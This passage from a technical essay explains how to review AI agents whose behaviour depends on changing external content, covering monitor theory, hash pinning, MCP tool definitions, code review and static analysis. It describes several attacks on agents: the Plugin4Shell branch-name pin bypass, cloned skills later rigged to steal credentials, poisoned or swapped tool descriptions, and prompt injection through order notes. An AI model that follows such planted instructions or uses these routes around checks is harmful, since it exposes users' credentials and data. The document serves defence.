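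Basin and colleagues mention administrative actions, such as giving a user new permissions, as another kind of action that most monitors can observe but not prevent. Many changes to external state are like this. A monitor on the shop's agent may detect that someone has edited a help page, but it can't prevent the edit, so it can't enforce a rule that the refund page never changes without approval. Refunds do pass through the monitor, so it can enforce a rule that the agent issues none while the page's current version is unapproved.

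Hamlen and colleagues had already found that the original account of monitors, as later work had refined it, counted too many policies as enforceable. It covered every policy whose violations a procedure can find in finite time by searching through a program's possible runs (the *co-recursively enumerable* policies), including some that no real monitor can enforce. For instance, a monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce a policy that programs never terminate, because terminating a program would break the policy.

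The monitor may also detect a violation too late. For example, a service might lend a resource to one program and hand it to another as soon as the first signals that it has finished. The policy is that these signals are always true. If the first program uses the resource again, the monitor detects the violation, but by then two programs have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to determine, at the time of the signal, whether the first program would ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. Hamlen and colleagues therefore count a policy as enforceable by a monitor only if it belongs to the original class and a rewriter can also enforce it. The rewriter's entire output, including any interventions built into it, must obey the policy.

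### Holding actions back

All these monitors either let an action happen or prevent it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. An edit automaton can hold an action back while the program carries on as if it had happened, then release the sequence once the whole of it is acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

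Edit automata can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as a requirement that any run that takes an action must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only terminate programs would never have to stop a run under this policy, because a run without an audit could still perform one later. An edit automaton instead withholds all actions until the audit takes place. Ligatti and colleagues show that this method works for all *renewal properties*, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and a procedure can check whether each finite run is acceptable. Under a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite initial segments are acceptable. All safety properties are renewal properties.

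The method fails when the program needs a real response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an e-mail and waits for the answer, which a monitor can't obtain without sending the message. The method also fails when delaying an action would change its effect. Agents often take irreversible actions, and Ray shows that a monitor which must decide before each such action can enforce strictly fewer policies than an edit automaton. For example, it can't enforce a rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it can't recall a payment it has let through, and blocking one may interrupt a run in which the confirmation was about to come.

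### Can "harmful" be written as a rule?

The theory starts from a precisely stated policy, written in terms of events that a mechanism can recognise. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why enforcement may then fail: the mechanism can't observe the events that matter, or it can't compute the answer from what it observes. With AI agents, people often get stuck on stating the policy, because they want to prevent "harmful" actions but can't say exactly which actions are harmful.

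Ray compares two rules for an assistant that handles e-mail and payments. Enforcing a daily cap on transfers to each recipient takes only a reliable clock and a running total, and the cap would also stop the shop's agent from splitting a refund in two. Enforcing a rule against sending personal data to unapproved recipients requires a model to judge whether a text contains personal data, and the model will sometimes be wrong. The monitor's guarantee is exact only for facts it can check reliably, so the operator can make only a rate claim for the rule on personal data.

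Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of agents. They found that 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. When they tried to infer one benchmark's rules from its expected answers, they found two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead was qualified. The expected response was to refuse one as a breach of privacy and to answer the other.

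When an organisation writes precise rules, ordinary code can often enforce them. Hong and colleagues analysed the rules for a customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 74% of them, including 42 of the 51 for customer service. Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable rules. For example, an airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the rule against it appeared only in the prompt. A check in the cancellation tool would prevent this in any external state where the flight records are correct. The 74% figure is probably too high for agents in general, because two of the three sets of rules came from the few benchmarks that state precise ones, and a language model wrote the third for the study.

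The remaining rules mostly concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation and common sense. An ordering rule is hard to enforce with an automaton like Schneider's when an agent asks its questions in free text, because there is no clear event for "has asked for the trip details". Hong and colleagues suggest splitting such a conversation between agents that run one after another. Another rule lets the agent offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, but doesn't define what counts as asking. The operator could instead block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but many customers who deserve compensation would never type the word alone.

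Even a complete set of checkable rules for individual actions may miss harm that builds up over a task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that run-time monitors give guarantees for only one step or a few steps. It also finds that no current system reliably connects the safety of single actions with the safety of whole tasks. The shop's agent might keep every refund under the limit and send only polite e-mails, yet ask one customer for so many photographs that she gives up a valid claim. Until the shop can say how many requests are too many, the reviewer can only estimate how often this happens.

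## Fixing external content so that it can be reviewed

A condition on the external state is easiest to check when it specifies one exact version. If the software accepts only the version of an item that the reviewer read, then Eₜ equals E₀ for that item, and later changes to it can't make the reviewer's findings out of date. This turns late binding back into early binding, so the operator can no longer change the item quickly. For some items in the inventory, that is unacceptable.

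### Copies, lock files, signatures and snapshots

The simplest method is to copy the content into the artifact. A skill like AIR's could include the setup instructions for Stitch in its folder instead of linking to them. The reviewer would then read them with everything else, and the owner of the linked domain would have no influence on the agent. But the copy goes out of date when Google corrects the original.

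Programmers usually fetch code packages by name and version. Molecule AI, which makes software for agents, warns in its documentation about a plugin that requires version `^0.32.0` of a package. The caret lets the installer install a later compatible release, including one published after the audit. A *lock file* records the exact version chosen for every package, including the packages those packages need, usually with a hash for each. The command `npm ci` installs what the lock file lists and stops if the file conflicts with the project's stated requirements, whereas `npm install` may change the lock file to resolve the conflict.

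For code in a Git repository, the equivalent is a *commit pin*, which refers to a commit by its 40-character hash. A commit is a snapshot of all the files. A branch name such as `main` refers to the newest commit on that branch. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of automated build steps on GitHub, where a project that refers to a step by branch runs whatever is on that branch at that moment.

For settings that have to change, the operator can use a *digital signature*. An authorised employee signs the new value with a secret key, and the program checks the signature with a matching public key stored in the artifact. An intruder on the shop's settings server then could not forge a new `max_refund`. But a signature only shows who approved a value, and the key holder could still sign a limit of 20000 instead of 200. The signed text also needs a version number or an expiry date that the program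 checks. Otherwise the intruder could restore last year's limit, whose signature is still valid.

Providers of hosted models often offer dated snapshots, such as OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, as well as a general name, such as `gpt-4o`, that moves to newer versions. The operator can't hash weights that stay on the provider's computers, so it has to trust the provider not to change the snapshot. Pinning a snapshot also doesn't fix the rest of the service. Anthropic reported that in August and September 2025, infrastructure faults made some of Claude's replies worse, although the company had not meant to change anything. Providers also retire old snapshots, so the operator will eventually have to move to a version that the reviewer has not tested.

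### A hash check, step by step

Suppose the shop pins its help page on damaged goods.

1. The reviewer saves the page and reads the saved copy.
2. A program calculates the copy's hash, for example with the function SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters.
3. The shop writes this hash into the artifact.
4. At run time, the agent's software fetches the page, keeps it away from the model and calculates the hash of the bytes that arrived.
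5. If the two hashes match, the software gives those same bytes to the model. If they differ, it uses the saved copy or passes the customer to staff.

The software must not fetch the page again after the comparison, because the server could return different content. The check also works against cloaked pages, because a page that differs from the reviewer's copy fails the comparison and never reaches the model.

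A matching hash shows that the file contains the same bytes the reviewer had. Two different files could in theory share a SHA-256 hash, but nobody has found such a pair. Git's 40-character hashes come from an older function, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Git has since adopted a version of SHA-1 that detects this kind of attack.

Bytes that match can still be harmful, because the reviewer may have overlooked a harmful line. They can also fetch further content, through a link like the one in AIR's skill or a command that installs the latest version of a package. The reviewer therefore has to follow the inventory from each pinned item to whatever it fetches, and either pin that too or record that it remains unpinned.

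### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, and a plugin may bundle skills, tool servers and commands. A marketplace lists where to fetch each plugin and can pin a plugin to a reviewed commit. In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four agents fetched the pinned commit by name but never compared what they received with the pin. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* identifies them as Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

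The attack relies on Git allowing almost any branch name, including 40 characters that look like a commit hash. When a name matches both a branch and a commit, `git checkout` chooses the branch, as Constantin explains in *Plugin4Shell* (2026). Someone who controls a plugin's repository can therefore name a branch after the pinned commit, put different code on it and make it the repository's default. The agent requests the pinned hash, receives the attacker's code and reports that it successfully installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then asked Git for `FETCH_HEAD`, a label for whatever Git fetched last, and a default branch with that name took precedence.

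An attacker first needs control of the repository, which could come from a stolen account or a change of owner. AIR had earlier reported that attackers hijacked 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents, by taking over the repositories behind them. Commit pins were supposed to fix this. Users didn't have to install anything new, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, as Trent points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026).

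The fix is a small check after the checkout. The agent uses Git to check which commit is actually in the folder and stops unless it is the pinned commit. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares AIR's account with the vendors' own pages. AIR reported the flaw to all four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it that month in Claude Code 2.1.179, though none of the release's nine notes mentions it. OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, with a public entry about verifying plugin checkouts. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published, and Digital Matters found no sign of one on 27 September. Even so, GitHub's documentation described a pinned installation as immune to branch moves. Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users and told AIR that it would not fix the flaw.

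AIR argues that no marketplace can fully solve the problem, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. A marketplace could accept only hosts that refuse hash-shaped branch names, which in practice means GitHub, but that would not have helped users of Gemini CLI. AIR again has a commercial interest in reporting the problem, and it advertises that its own marketplace's customers were unaffected. OpenAI's changelog entry is good independent evidence that the check was missing, at least in Codex. A reviewer who relies on a pin can test it by setting up a repository with a misleading branch name and checking which files the agent fetches.

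### Cloned skills that turned malicious

A working pin protects against a simpler trick, in which someone publishes a harmless item, waits, and then publishes a harmful update. In August 2026, the security company Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes one campaign on skills.sh, in which attackers copied real skills and published them under names that were easy to mistake for the originals. The copies were harmless while they gathered installs, but the attackers later added instructions to look for access keys, cloud credentials and database logins. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installs, though this figure counts downloads and doesn't measure how many people lost anything.

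Anyone who reviewed a copy during its clean period would have correctly found nothing harmful. A user who had pinned that version would have kept it, and the update would have arrived as a few changed lines to review, where a search for database passwords is easy to spot.

Pinning can also preserve a malicious version, as it would have for anyone who first installed the skill after the change. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills they found, but users still had to delete installed copies themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. An operator who pins items therefore needs a way to withdraw a version quickly from every machine that has it.

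### Tool definitions that change after approval

Many agents get their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The agent's software, called the client, sends a `tools/list` request to a server. The server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema specifying the inputs the tool accepts. The client passes this list to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs.

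A user typically approves a server or a tool once, but the server can return a different description next time. The description of the shop's e-mail tool might at first be "Sends a message to a customer", and a month later include an instruction for the agent to first copy the customer's order history into the message. The tool's name and schema are the same, so a client that stores approvals by name will not prompt the user again. Pinning the server's address doesn't help because, as Red Hat notes, the owner can change what the server returns without a commit or a review.

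In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published a warning about tool descriptions. Its main example was a tool for adding two numbers, whose description contained an instruction for the model to read the user's private access key and pass it to the tool as an extra input. The client's approval window did not show the user the full text. Invariant Labs also described a "rug pull", in which a server changes its description after approval, and recommended that clients pin tool descriptions with a hash.

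The code editor Cursor had a related flaw, CVE-2025-54136, which Check Point Research disclosed in August 2025. A project could include a file with an entry that named a tool server and gave the command to start it. Cursor asked the user to approve the entry, then tied the approval to the entry's name. A colleague with write access to the project could wait for the approval and then replace the harmless command with any other, which Cursor would run without asking again. Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again after any change to the entry. A client that remembers tools by name makes the same mistake with tool descriptions.

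MCP's current specification, dated 28 July 2026, leaves most of this to the client. A server's set of tools may change over time (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). A server that supports change notices "should" send one when this happens, but that is only a recommendation, and a dishonest server can ignore it. According to the list of changes since the previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients must now opt in to these notices. Servers must also state how long a client may treat the list of tools as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Some clients have ignored the notices. In *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users discuss a client that did not fetch the list again during a session.

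The page on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also requires clients to distrust annotations, a server's own statements about how its tools behave, unless they trust the server. It does not require clients to store a hash of an approved tool definition or to ask for approval again when the definition changes.

An MCP client can detect changes to tool definitions and hold them for review. It puts each definition into a standard form, so that a different field order doesn't change the hash, and stores a hash of everything the model will receive. At each new `tools/list`, it compares the hashes. If one differs, the client withholds that tool, shows the user the old and new text, and waits for approval. Hashing each tool separately works better than hashing the whole list, because the specification allows a server to show different tools to users with different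 permissions.

ETDI, a 2025 proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, would require a tool's provider to sign each definition and give it a version number. Any change would need a new version and the user's renewed approval. The signature would stop an impostor from offering a tool under a known company's name, but renewed approval would still matter because the company itself, or someone who had stolen its key, could sign a harmful definition. The specification's current format for tool definitions has no field for a signature or a version.

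Even a perfect check of a tool's definition cannot show whether its behaviour has changed. The e-mail company could leave its description unchanged and start sending a copy of every message elsewhere. Approving tools one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. In a post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) observes that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, and that the risk depends on the combination.

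### What pinning costs

A pinned item doesn't receive security fixes until someone changes the pin. With Plugin4Shell, automatic updates could deliver an attacker's code to users of a plugin, but they also delivered the repaired version of Claude Code. An organisation that pinned Claude Code and updated it only for announced security fixes would have kept the flaw, because the release notes didn't mention the repair. According to a report cited by Digital Matters, none of the four vendors had published an advisory by 18 September.

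A common compromise is to accept new versions only after they have been public for a week or so, with exceptions for urgent fixes. This gives other people time to discover a malicious release. It works less well if everyone waits, and it doesn't protect against a page that changes without a version number.

If employees must approve a tool definition again each time it changes, someone who uses ten tool servers, each of which rewords one definition a month, would receive about 120 requests a year. Nearly all would concern harmless changes, and people who see that many harmless requests soon approve them without reading. It is probably better for one person to review each change for the whole organisation, as long as they do it promptly.

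Pinning does not make sense for some content. Nobody can calculate the hash of an e-mail that a customer will write tomorrow, and a search tool that returned only reviewed results would be limited to a small collection. Stock levels, delivery times and account balances are also unsuitable for pinning, because they are useful only while they are current. The operator can fix the form of such content, for example its length or the range of a number, but the reviewer has to assume that it could be anything within those limits.

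### Stores that ban remote code

Two large software stores have gone beyond pinning and banned code that arrives after review. Google requires Chrome extensions in the current format, Manifest V3, to contain all their logic in the package the developer submits. An extension may not load a script from a server or run a downloaded string as code. It also may not include an interpreter that runs complex commands fetched as data, which would be an easy way around the rule.

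Apple's App Review Guidelines forbid apps from downloading or running code that introduces or changes features. Apple's test depends on what the code does to the app, while Google's depends mostly on where the code comes from. A scanner can find a link to a remote script, but deciding whether a download changes an app's features often takes judgement, and a reviewer who sees only the submitted app has to rely partly on the developer to follow the rule.

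Both companies allow exceptions. Chrome extensions can fetch data and remote configuration, including settings that turn on features whose code is already in the package. They can also run remote code in isolated pages, or through special interfaces for debugging and user-installed scripts. Apple lets teaching apps download code that the student can view and edit. It also allows small web-based apps and games, chatbots and plug-ins inside an app, and makes the app's developer responsible for them. Its developer agreement permits apps to download interpreted code if it doesn't change the app's main purpose or bypass the system's security.

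The shop's `max_refund` setting would satisfy Google's rule, because the code that uses it is in the package. The help pages are harder to classify. They are data in the ordinary sense, but a language model that reads them and then calls tools is close to an interpreter of fetched commands.

A skill registry could adopt a similar ban with moderate disruption. By Snyk's count, a ban on run-time dependencies that control the agent would affect few ClawHub authors. A ban on all outside content that a model processes would affect about six times as many skills, including many whose purpose is to read such content. Enforcing the narrower ban would depend on a scanner's ability to recognise these dependencies.

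### Which of the support agent's inputs can be pinned?

The help pages can be pinned even though 30 people edit them. An editor approves each new version, a program adds its hash to a signed list, and the agent reads only pages whose hashes are on the list. A correction then takes perhaps an hour to reach the agent instead of a minute, and the agent uses the previous version until it arrives.

The shop has to treat the e-mail tool's definition and its delivery reports separately. It can store a hash of the definition and withhold the tool if the definition changes, but it can't pin the delivery reports, because they are new each time.

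If the provider offers dated snapshots of the language model, the shop can ask for one and record its planned withdrawal date. The shop can't verify that the provider uses that snapshot for every reply.

Staff raise `max_refund` when the queue grows, so pinning it to $100 would defeat its purpose. The shop can instead require a signature on each new value, restrict values to $0 to $200 in the code, and release changes within that range in stages. This supports the conditional claim that no single refund exceeds $200 without staff approval.

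The shop can't pin the order records, because they change with every purchase. Even if the shop withholds the note to the courier from the model, customers also write to the agent directly, and some ask about the note.

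## What code review and static analysis can establish

The shop can't pin its order records, and it won't pin `max_refund`. But the code that receives them is part of the artifact and stays the same after the review, so a reviewer can work out what that code would do with any value that might arrive. A person does this by reading the code, and a static analysis tool does it by calculation. Both methods work well when the code uses a fetched value in a fixed way, as in a comparison, but much less well when the value is itself code or prose for a language model.

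### Four questions about each external read

The inventory shows the reviewer where the program reads external state. At each of these places, the reviewer asks four questions.

*Does the program check the value?* The program itself has to check the value after fetching it and before using it, on every path through the code that leads to a use. Even if the shop's settings page refuses any limit above $200, someone could change the number directly in the database.

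*What happens if the value is missing or malformed?* The settings server will sometimes be down. If the program then treats the limit as zero, staff have to handle every refund, which is slow but safe. If it skips the comparison, there is no limit until the server comes back. Malformed values can be worse because they may look valid. An employee used to decimal commas might type "200,00", and a program that drops commas would read this as 20000.

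*What is the worst value that the checks permit?* The reviewer should look for the most harmful value that would pass. People tend to review a program with the expected value in mind, which here is about $100. More than one value may be harmful, since a limit of zero costs the shop no money but could leave the staff with more cases than they can handle.

*Can the value become an instruction or code?* A customer's name is harmless on a parcel label. But if the program pastes it into a database query, the database may run part of it as a command, and if the program pastes it into a prompt, the model may follow it as an instruction.

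Suppose the shop has already pinned its help pages. The reviewer's answers for four of the agent's inputs might then look like this:

| Input | Does the program check it? | If it is missing or malformed | Worst value permitted | Instruction or code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `max_refund` | Only that it is a number | Staff handle all refunds | Any number, however large | No |
| Help page | Yes, against the list of approved hashes | The agent uses the previous version | A misleading page that an editor approved | Instruction to the model |
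| Note to the courier | Only its length, up to 500 characters | The model gets the order without a note | Any text of that length | Instruction to the model |
| Delivery report | No | The agent may send the e-mail again | Any text of any length | Instruction to the model |

The table shows two easy repairs for the developer, an upper limit on `max_refund` and a fixed format for delivery reports. The note to the courier is harder to repair, because a 500-character limit does little to restrict the content a model could receive.

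### What human reviewers find

Ordinary code review often doesn't go into questions like these. Bacchelli and Bird studied review at Microsoft in the early 2010s in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Of the managers they surveyed, 44% said finding defects was the main reason for review. But only 14% of the 570 review comments they classified concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code. Most of the defects were simple slips in logic, and five comments were about security. Developers said the hardest part of reviewing was understanding the change, especially in files they didn't know.

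*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports similar findings from Google, based on a survey and the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. All 44 survey respondents agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but only two said that the comments on the recent change they were asked about had found a bug. According to one of the company's first employees, Google introduced review mainly so that developers would write code that others could understand.

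An approval from this kind of review is decent evidence that a colleague read the change and found it reasonable, but weak evidence that anyone considered what a settings server might send next year. Someone who relies on an approval to cover that later content should ask whether the reviewer answered the four questions, and for which inputs.

### Changes that never reach a reviewer

Code review usually starts with a commit. At Google, every commit to the main repository had to go through the review tool first, which also ran automatic tests and checks. An employee who raises `max_refund` on a settings page makes no commit, so the change triggers neither a colleague's review nor the automatic tests. Edits to help pages and new tool definitions on another company's server bypass review in the same way.

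Some organisations keep their settings in the code repository, so that a change to a setting becomes a commit like any other, but reviewing it may still add little. Eight respondents to the Google survey described the comments on their change as unhelpful, and three of them explained that they had made a small configuration change, for which review had less impact. Three answers don't prove much, but the explanation is plausible, because the reviewer of such a change sees 100 replaced by 200 and doesn't see the code that uses the number.

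This is easier if someone has already answered the four questions. Once a code review has established what happens for every limit from $0 to $200, the person approving a new limit only has to confirm that it is in that range and makes business sense.

### AI reviewers

AI agents now write much of the code that needs review and do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) and found that 84% of those written by agents either had no recorded review or were reviewed only by agents. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment.

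*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested how many known defects AI reviewers find in 174 verified cases from real projects. The best systems caught about a third, and the paper recommends using them to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged. About 78% of the comments made by Gemini Code Assist, Google's reviewing tool, were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the defects. A developer could not tell from the comments alone that it had missed the rest.

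These figures have errors in both directions. A model chose which defects counted as detectable, so the test may leave out some that a person would catch, and the systems may have seen some of the public code and its fixes in training. At least one system used GPT-5.2, which is no longer among the strongest models, so the detection rate has probably risen. The earlier *CR-Bench* (2026) is more relevant to external state. It found that AI reviewers did worse on defects that affected usability or whether a feature did its job. These defects often depend on the program's environment, which includes remote settings, or on other software that the submitted change doesn't show.

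Developers also act on AI comments less often than on human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which covers 3,109 pull requests, found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by agents and 68% of those reviewed only by people. The second comparison is hard to interpret because people may choose to review the changes that look most promising.

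*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that agents can replace human inspection. It points out that a person typically reads only the changed lines, whereas an agent can consider the full file, all the tests, the project's documentation and the history of every function involved, with the same care at any hour. These advantages help with the four questions, since people are bad at tasks like tracing one setting through 300 files. But all of that material exists at review time, and neither an agent nor a person can read next month's version of a web page.

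### How static analysis treats an unknown value

A static analysis tool has the same limitation, and deals with it by considering every value that could arrive. If a program fetches a number, the tool starts by assuming it could be any number. When the code branches, the tool follows both branches. This is called *over-approximation* because the result also includes combinations that never occur. As with the conservative approximations described earlier, a warning may be false but a clean result is reliable.

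*Taint analysis* uses this approach to find out where outside data can go. The person running the tool names the *sources*, such as fields that customers can fill in, and the *sinks*, which are sensitive uses such as a payment or a database command. The shop's note to the courier might produce a warning as follows:

1. The program reads an order record, and the tool marks the note as tainted.
2. The program joins the note and the order number into one line of text. The tool marks the whole line as tainted.
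3. A function in another file inserts that line into a database query, which becomes tainted too.
4. The program sends the query to the database. This is a sink, so the tool reports the path from step 1 to step 4.

If the program had passed the note through a function that makes text safe for queries, the tool would have removed the mark at that point. The tool usually doesn't verify that such a function works. It relies on a list of functions that somebody considered adequate, so the reviewer should read that list.

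Trail of Bits' *Agentic Actions Auditor*, a set of audit instructions from a security company, applies the same idea to AI agents that run in GitHub's automated workflows, with the model's prompt as the sink. The auditor must start each trace where an outsider can write something, list every intermediate step, and mark any step that happens at run time, since static analysis can't detect it. According to the instructions, reviewers most often miss data that reaches the prompt through an environment variable, because the prompt itself then looks safe.

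### A bound on one refund

Taint analysis shows that a fetched value can reach a payment. *Range analysis* shows how large the payment can get, by calculating the lowest and highest value that each variable could have. Take a simplified version of the shop's refund code, which pays up to the limit and leaves any remainder to staff:

amount = min(requested, max_refund)

The model supplies `requested`, and the settings server supplies `max_refund`. The smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them. So if `requested` is at most a and `max_refund` is at most b, then `amount` is at most the smaller of a and b. The result depends on what the code checks beforehand:

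| Checks in the code | requested | max_refund | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| `max_refund` must be from 0 to 200 | Any number | 0 to 200 | At most 200 |
| `requested` must also be 0 or more | 0 or more | 0 to 200 | 0 to 200 |

Without a check, refunds are unbounded, because the server could send a limit of a million dollars and the model could request all of it. With the check in the second row, each refund is at most $200, whatever the server sends or the model does. If a note to the courier leads the model to request $5,000, the code still pays no more than $200. The earlier claim was conditional, but it now holds in every case because the program enforces the condition itself.

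The third row covers a mistake that is easy to miss by eye. If the model requests a refund of −$50, the smaller of the two numbers is −50, and a payment service might treat the negative refund as a charge to the customer.

How the developer writes the check also matters. A Python program might reject a limit if `max_refund < 0 or max_refund > 200`. But Python's standard reader for JSON, a common format for settings, accepts the special value NaN ("not a number"), which passes this check because both comparisons are false. The line `min(requested, max_refund)` then returns the full requested amount, because its comparison with NaN is also false. The developer can fix this by having the program continue only if `0 <= max_refund <= 200` is true. An analysis tool that tracks NaN separately would report the first version.

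The $200 bound applies to each refund separately. The model decides how often to call the refund tool, and this code doesn't limit the number of calls, so the total has no upper bound. To bound it, the shop needs a run-time monitor that adds up refunds across conversations.

### Reflection, eval and other hidden calls

The claim about refunds is true only if the tool has found every place where the program can issue one. To find them, the tool builds a *call graph*, a map of which functions each function in the program may call. Some programming language features leave gaps in this map. With *reflection*, a program selects a function or a class (a bundle of functions and data) by a name that it may compute while running. `eval`, a command in JavaScript and other languages, runs text as code. With *dynamic loading*, a program adds code from a file or a server after it has started.

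A tool could over-approximate here too, by assuming that a reflective call might reach any function and that `eval` might do anything. It would then report a possible unchecked refund in almost every program that uses these features, and developers would stop using it. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits et al., 2015) describes the usual compromise. An analysis is *sound* if its result covers every possible run of the program. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program tool that was sound, because designers all make deliberate exceptions. A typical tool covers all the behaviours of ordinary language features but treats `eval` as doing nothing unless it can determine in advance the text passed to it. Livshits and colleagues call such an analysis *soundy*.

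"In Defense of Soundiness" defends analysis tools that are sound except for certain language features, since a tool that misses some bugs is still useful for finding others. It objects that these exceptions often go unmentioned or appear only in passing, and that a tool which is sound "except for `eval`" can establish little about a program that calls `eval` throughout. A reviewer who wants to base a universal claim on a clean result therefore needs the tool's list of exceptions, a search of the artifact for those features, and a person to read each use.

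The tools don't help much with this. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) examines three widely used Java tools and gives an example of about ten lines. The program stores the name "Target" in a variable, loads the class with that name and calls one of its methods. The tool OPAL can resolve such a name only if it appears directly in the loading command. It leaves the call out of the call graph without warning, so a taint analysis built on the graph could miss a leak. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) had already described the same weakness. A better tool could find the name in this example because it is in the code, but no tool could find it there if the program fetched it from a settings server.

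Rafieian and colleagues built a system that compares a tool's map of calls with the calls that occur when programs run. It found 1,459 missing calls, explained most of them with the help of an AI agent, and added warnings to the tools where their analysis stopped. In programs new to the system, the warnings flagged between 74% and 92% of the gaps. A coding agent used the reports to rewrite programs, removing 30 of 47 problem patterns without breaking the programs. A reviewer can ask a developer for the same kind of rewrite. If the program checks the fetched name against a short list of permitted functions, the tool only has to consider the functions on that list.

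The gaps can be very large in ordinary software. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 tools on 1,000 Android apps and also ran each app for five minutes with random inputs. On average, the tools' maps lacked 61% of the functions that ran in those five minutes. The main reason was that Android and other frameworks call many of an app's functions, so those calls don't appear in the app's own code. When the researchers tried the tools on a known piece of malware that starts this way, only 4 of the 13 could reach the point that triggers it. Android apps depend heavily on frameworks, so the tools would probably miss less in a small server program. A reviewer can still easily make the same comparison by checking whether all the functions seen in the trial run appear in the tool's map.

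### Code that arrives after the review

Dynamic loading from a server is the extreme case, because the missing code may not exist yet at review time. Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues (2014), in *Execute This! Analyzing Unsafe and Malicious Dynamic Code Loading in Android Applications*, tested this on Google's app store, which analysed each app before admitting it. In April 2013 they submitted an app with a download button that fetched code from their server and ran it. The store accepted the app within about 90 minutes, and the server's logs showed that Google's system had not requested the download. The code was harmless and went only to the researchers' own devices. They concluded from the experiment that no analysis before release can be guaranteed to cover all the code an app will eventually run.

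The store could not simply reject every app that loads code, because honest developers do it too. Poeplau and colleagues wrote a static analysis tool to look for loading techniques in 1,632 popular apps and found them in 32%. That figure needs some care, since the most common technique was a command for running other programs, and apps mostly use it to run programs already on the system. Apps also loaded code to test new versions on some of their users, add features, or update their advertising software.

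Apps that loaded code for legitimate reasons could still be dangerous. The tool classified 9.25% of the apps as vulnerable, meaning that an attacker could replace the code they loaded. In one game, an advertising component fetched its own updates over an unencrypted connection and didn't verify who had sent them. The researchers took over the connection on a test device and got the game to run their code with all the game's permissions. The company that made the component said more than 10,000 apps contained it.

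Even without access to the downloaded code, static analysis located the instruction that loaded it and showed whether the connection was secure and whether other apps could overwrite the file. To check the code itself, Poeplau and colleagues proposed that Android hash anything an app tries to load at run time and run it only if the hash is on a list from a verification service. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, a 2026 survey, still lists dynamic loading among the techniques for which static analysis may not be enough.

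### When the interpreter is a language model

Range analysis works on the refund line because the programming language defines exactly what `min` does, but no comparable definition exists for how a model responds to a paragraph. If an editor changes "ask for a photograph" to "you may ask for a photograph", the agent might ask just as often as before or hardly at all, and there is no rule for calculating which.

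The third review question also becomes much harder. For a limit between $0 and $200, the worst values are at the two ends of the range, and the reviewer can examine both. Notes of up to 500 characters have no equivalent extremes to check, because a very short note may be more harmful than a long one, and two notes that differ by one word may have opposite effects. The reviewer can test some of them, but testing supports a rate claim at best.

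Taint analysis still gives correct answers, but they aren't very informative. Any part of the model's input could affect any part of its output, so a sound tool has to mark all of the output as tainted by all of the input. In the shop's case, four kinds of text reach the model: help pages, order records, texts from the e-mail company and the customer's own messages. The model's output can reach two sinks, a refund and an e-mail, so the tool reports eight paths. It would report the same eight however resistant the model was to prompt injection.

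Semia, the audit tool described earlier, translates the prose in skills before analysing it. This makes existing text easier to analyse but doesn't solve the problem, because Semia can translate only the text it has. The translation also records only the instructed behaviour, and the agent that later reads the instructions may do something else.

The analysis is most useful when it makes no assumptions about the model. For example, the proof of the refund bound allowed `requested` to be any number, so it didn't depend on the model's judgement. A reviewer can look for other claims of this form by assuming that the model returns the worst possible output at every step, then reading the surrounding code to see what that output could cause. For the e-mail tool, the code might guarantee that messages go only to the address on the customer's order, but it could not guarantee that the messages are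 true.

### What skill scanners detect

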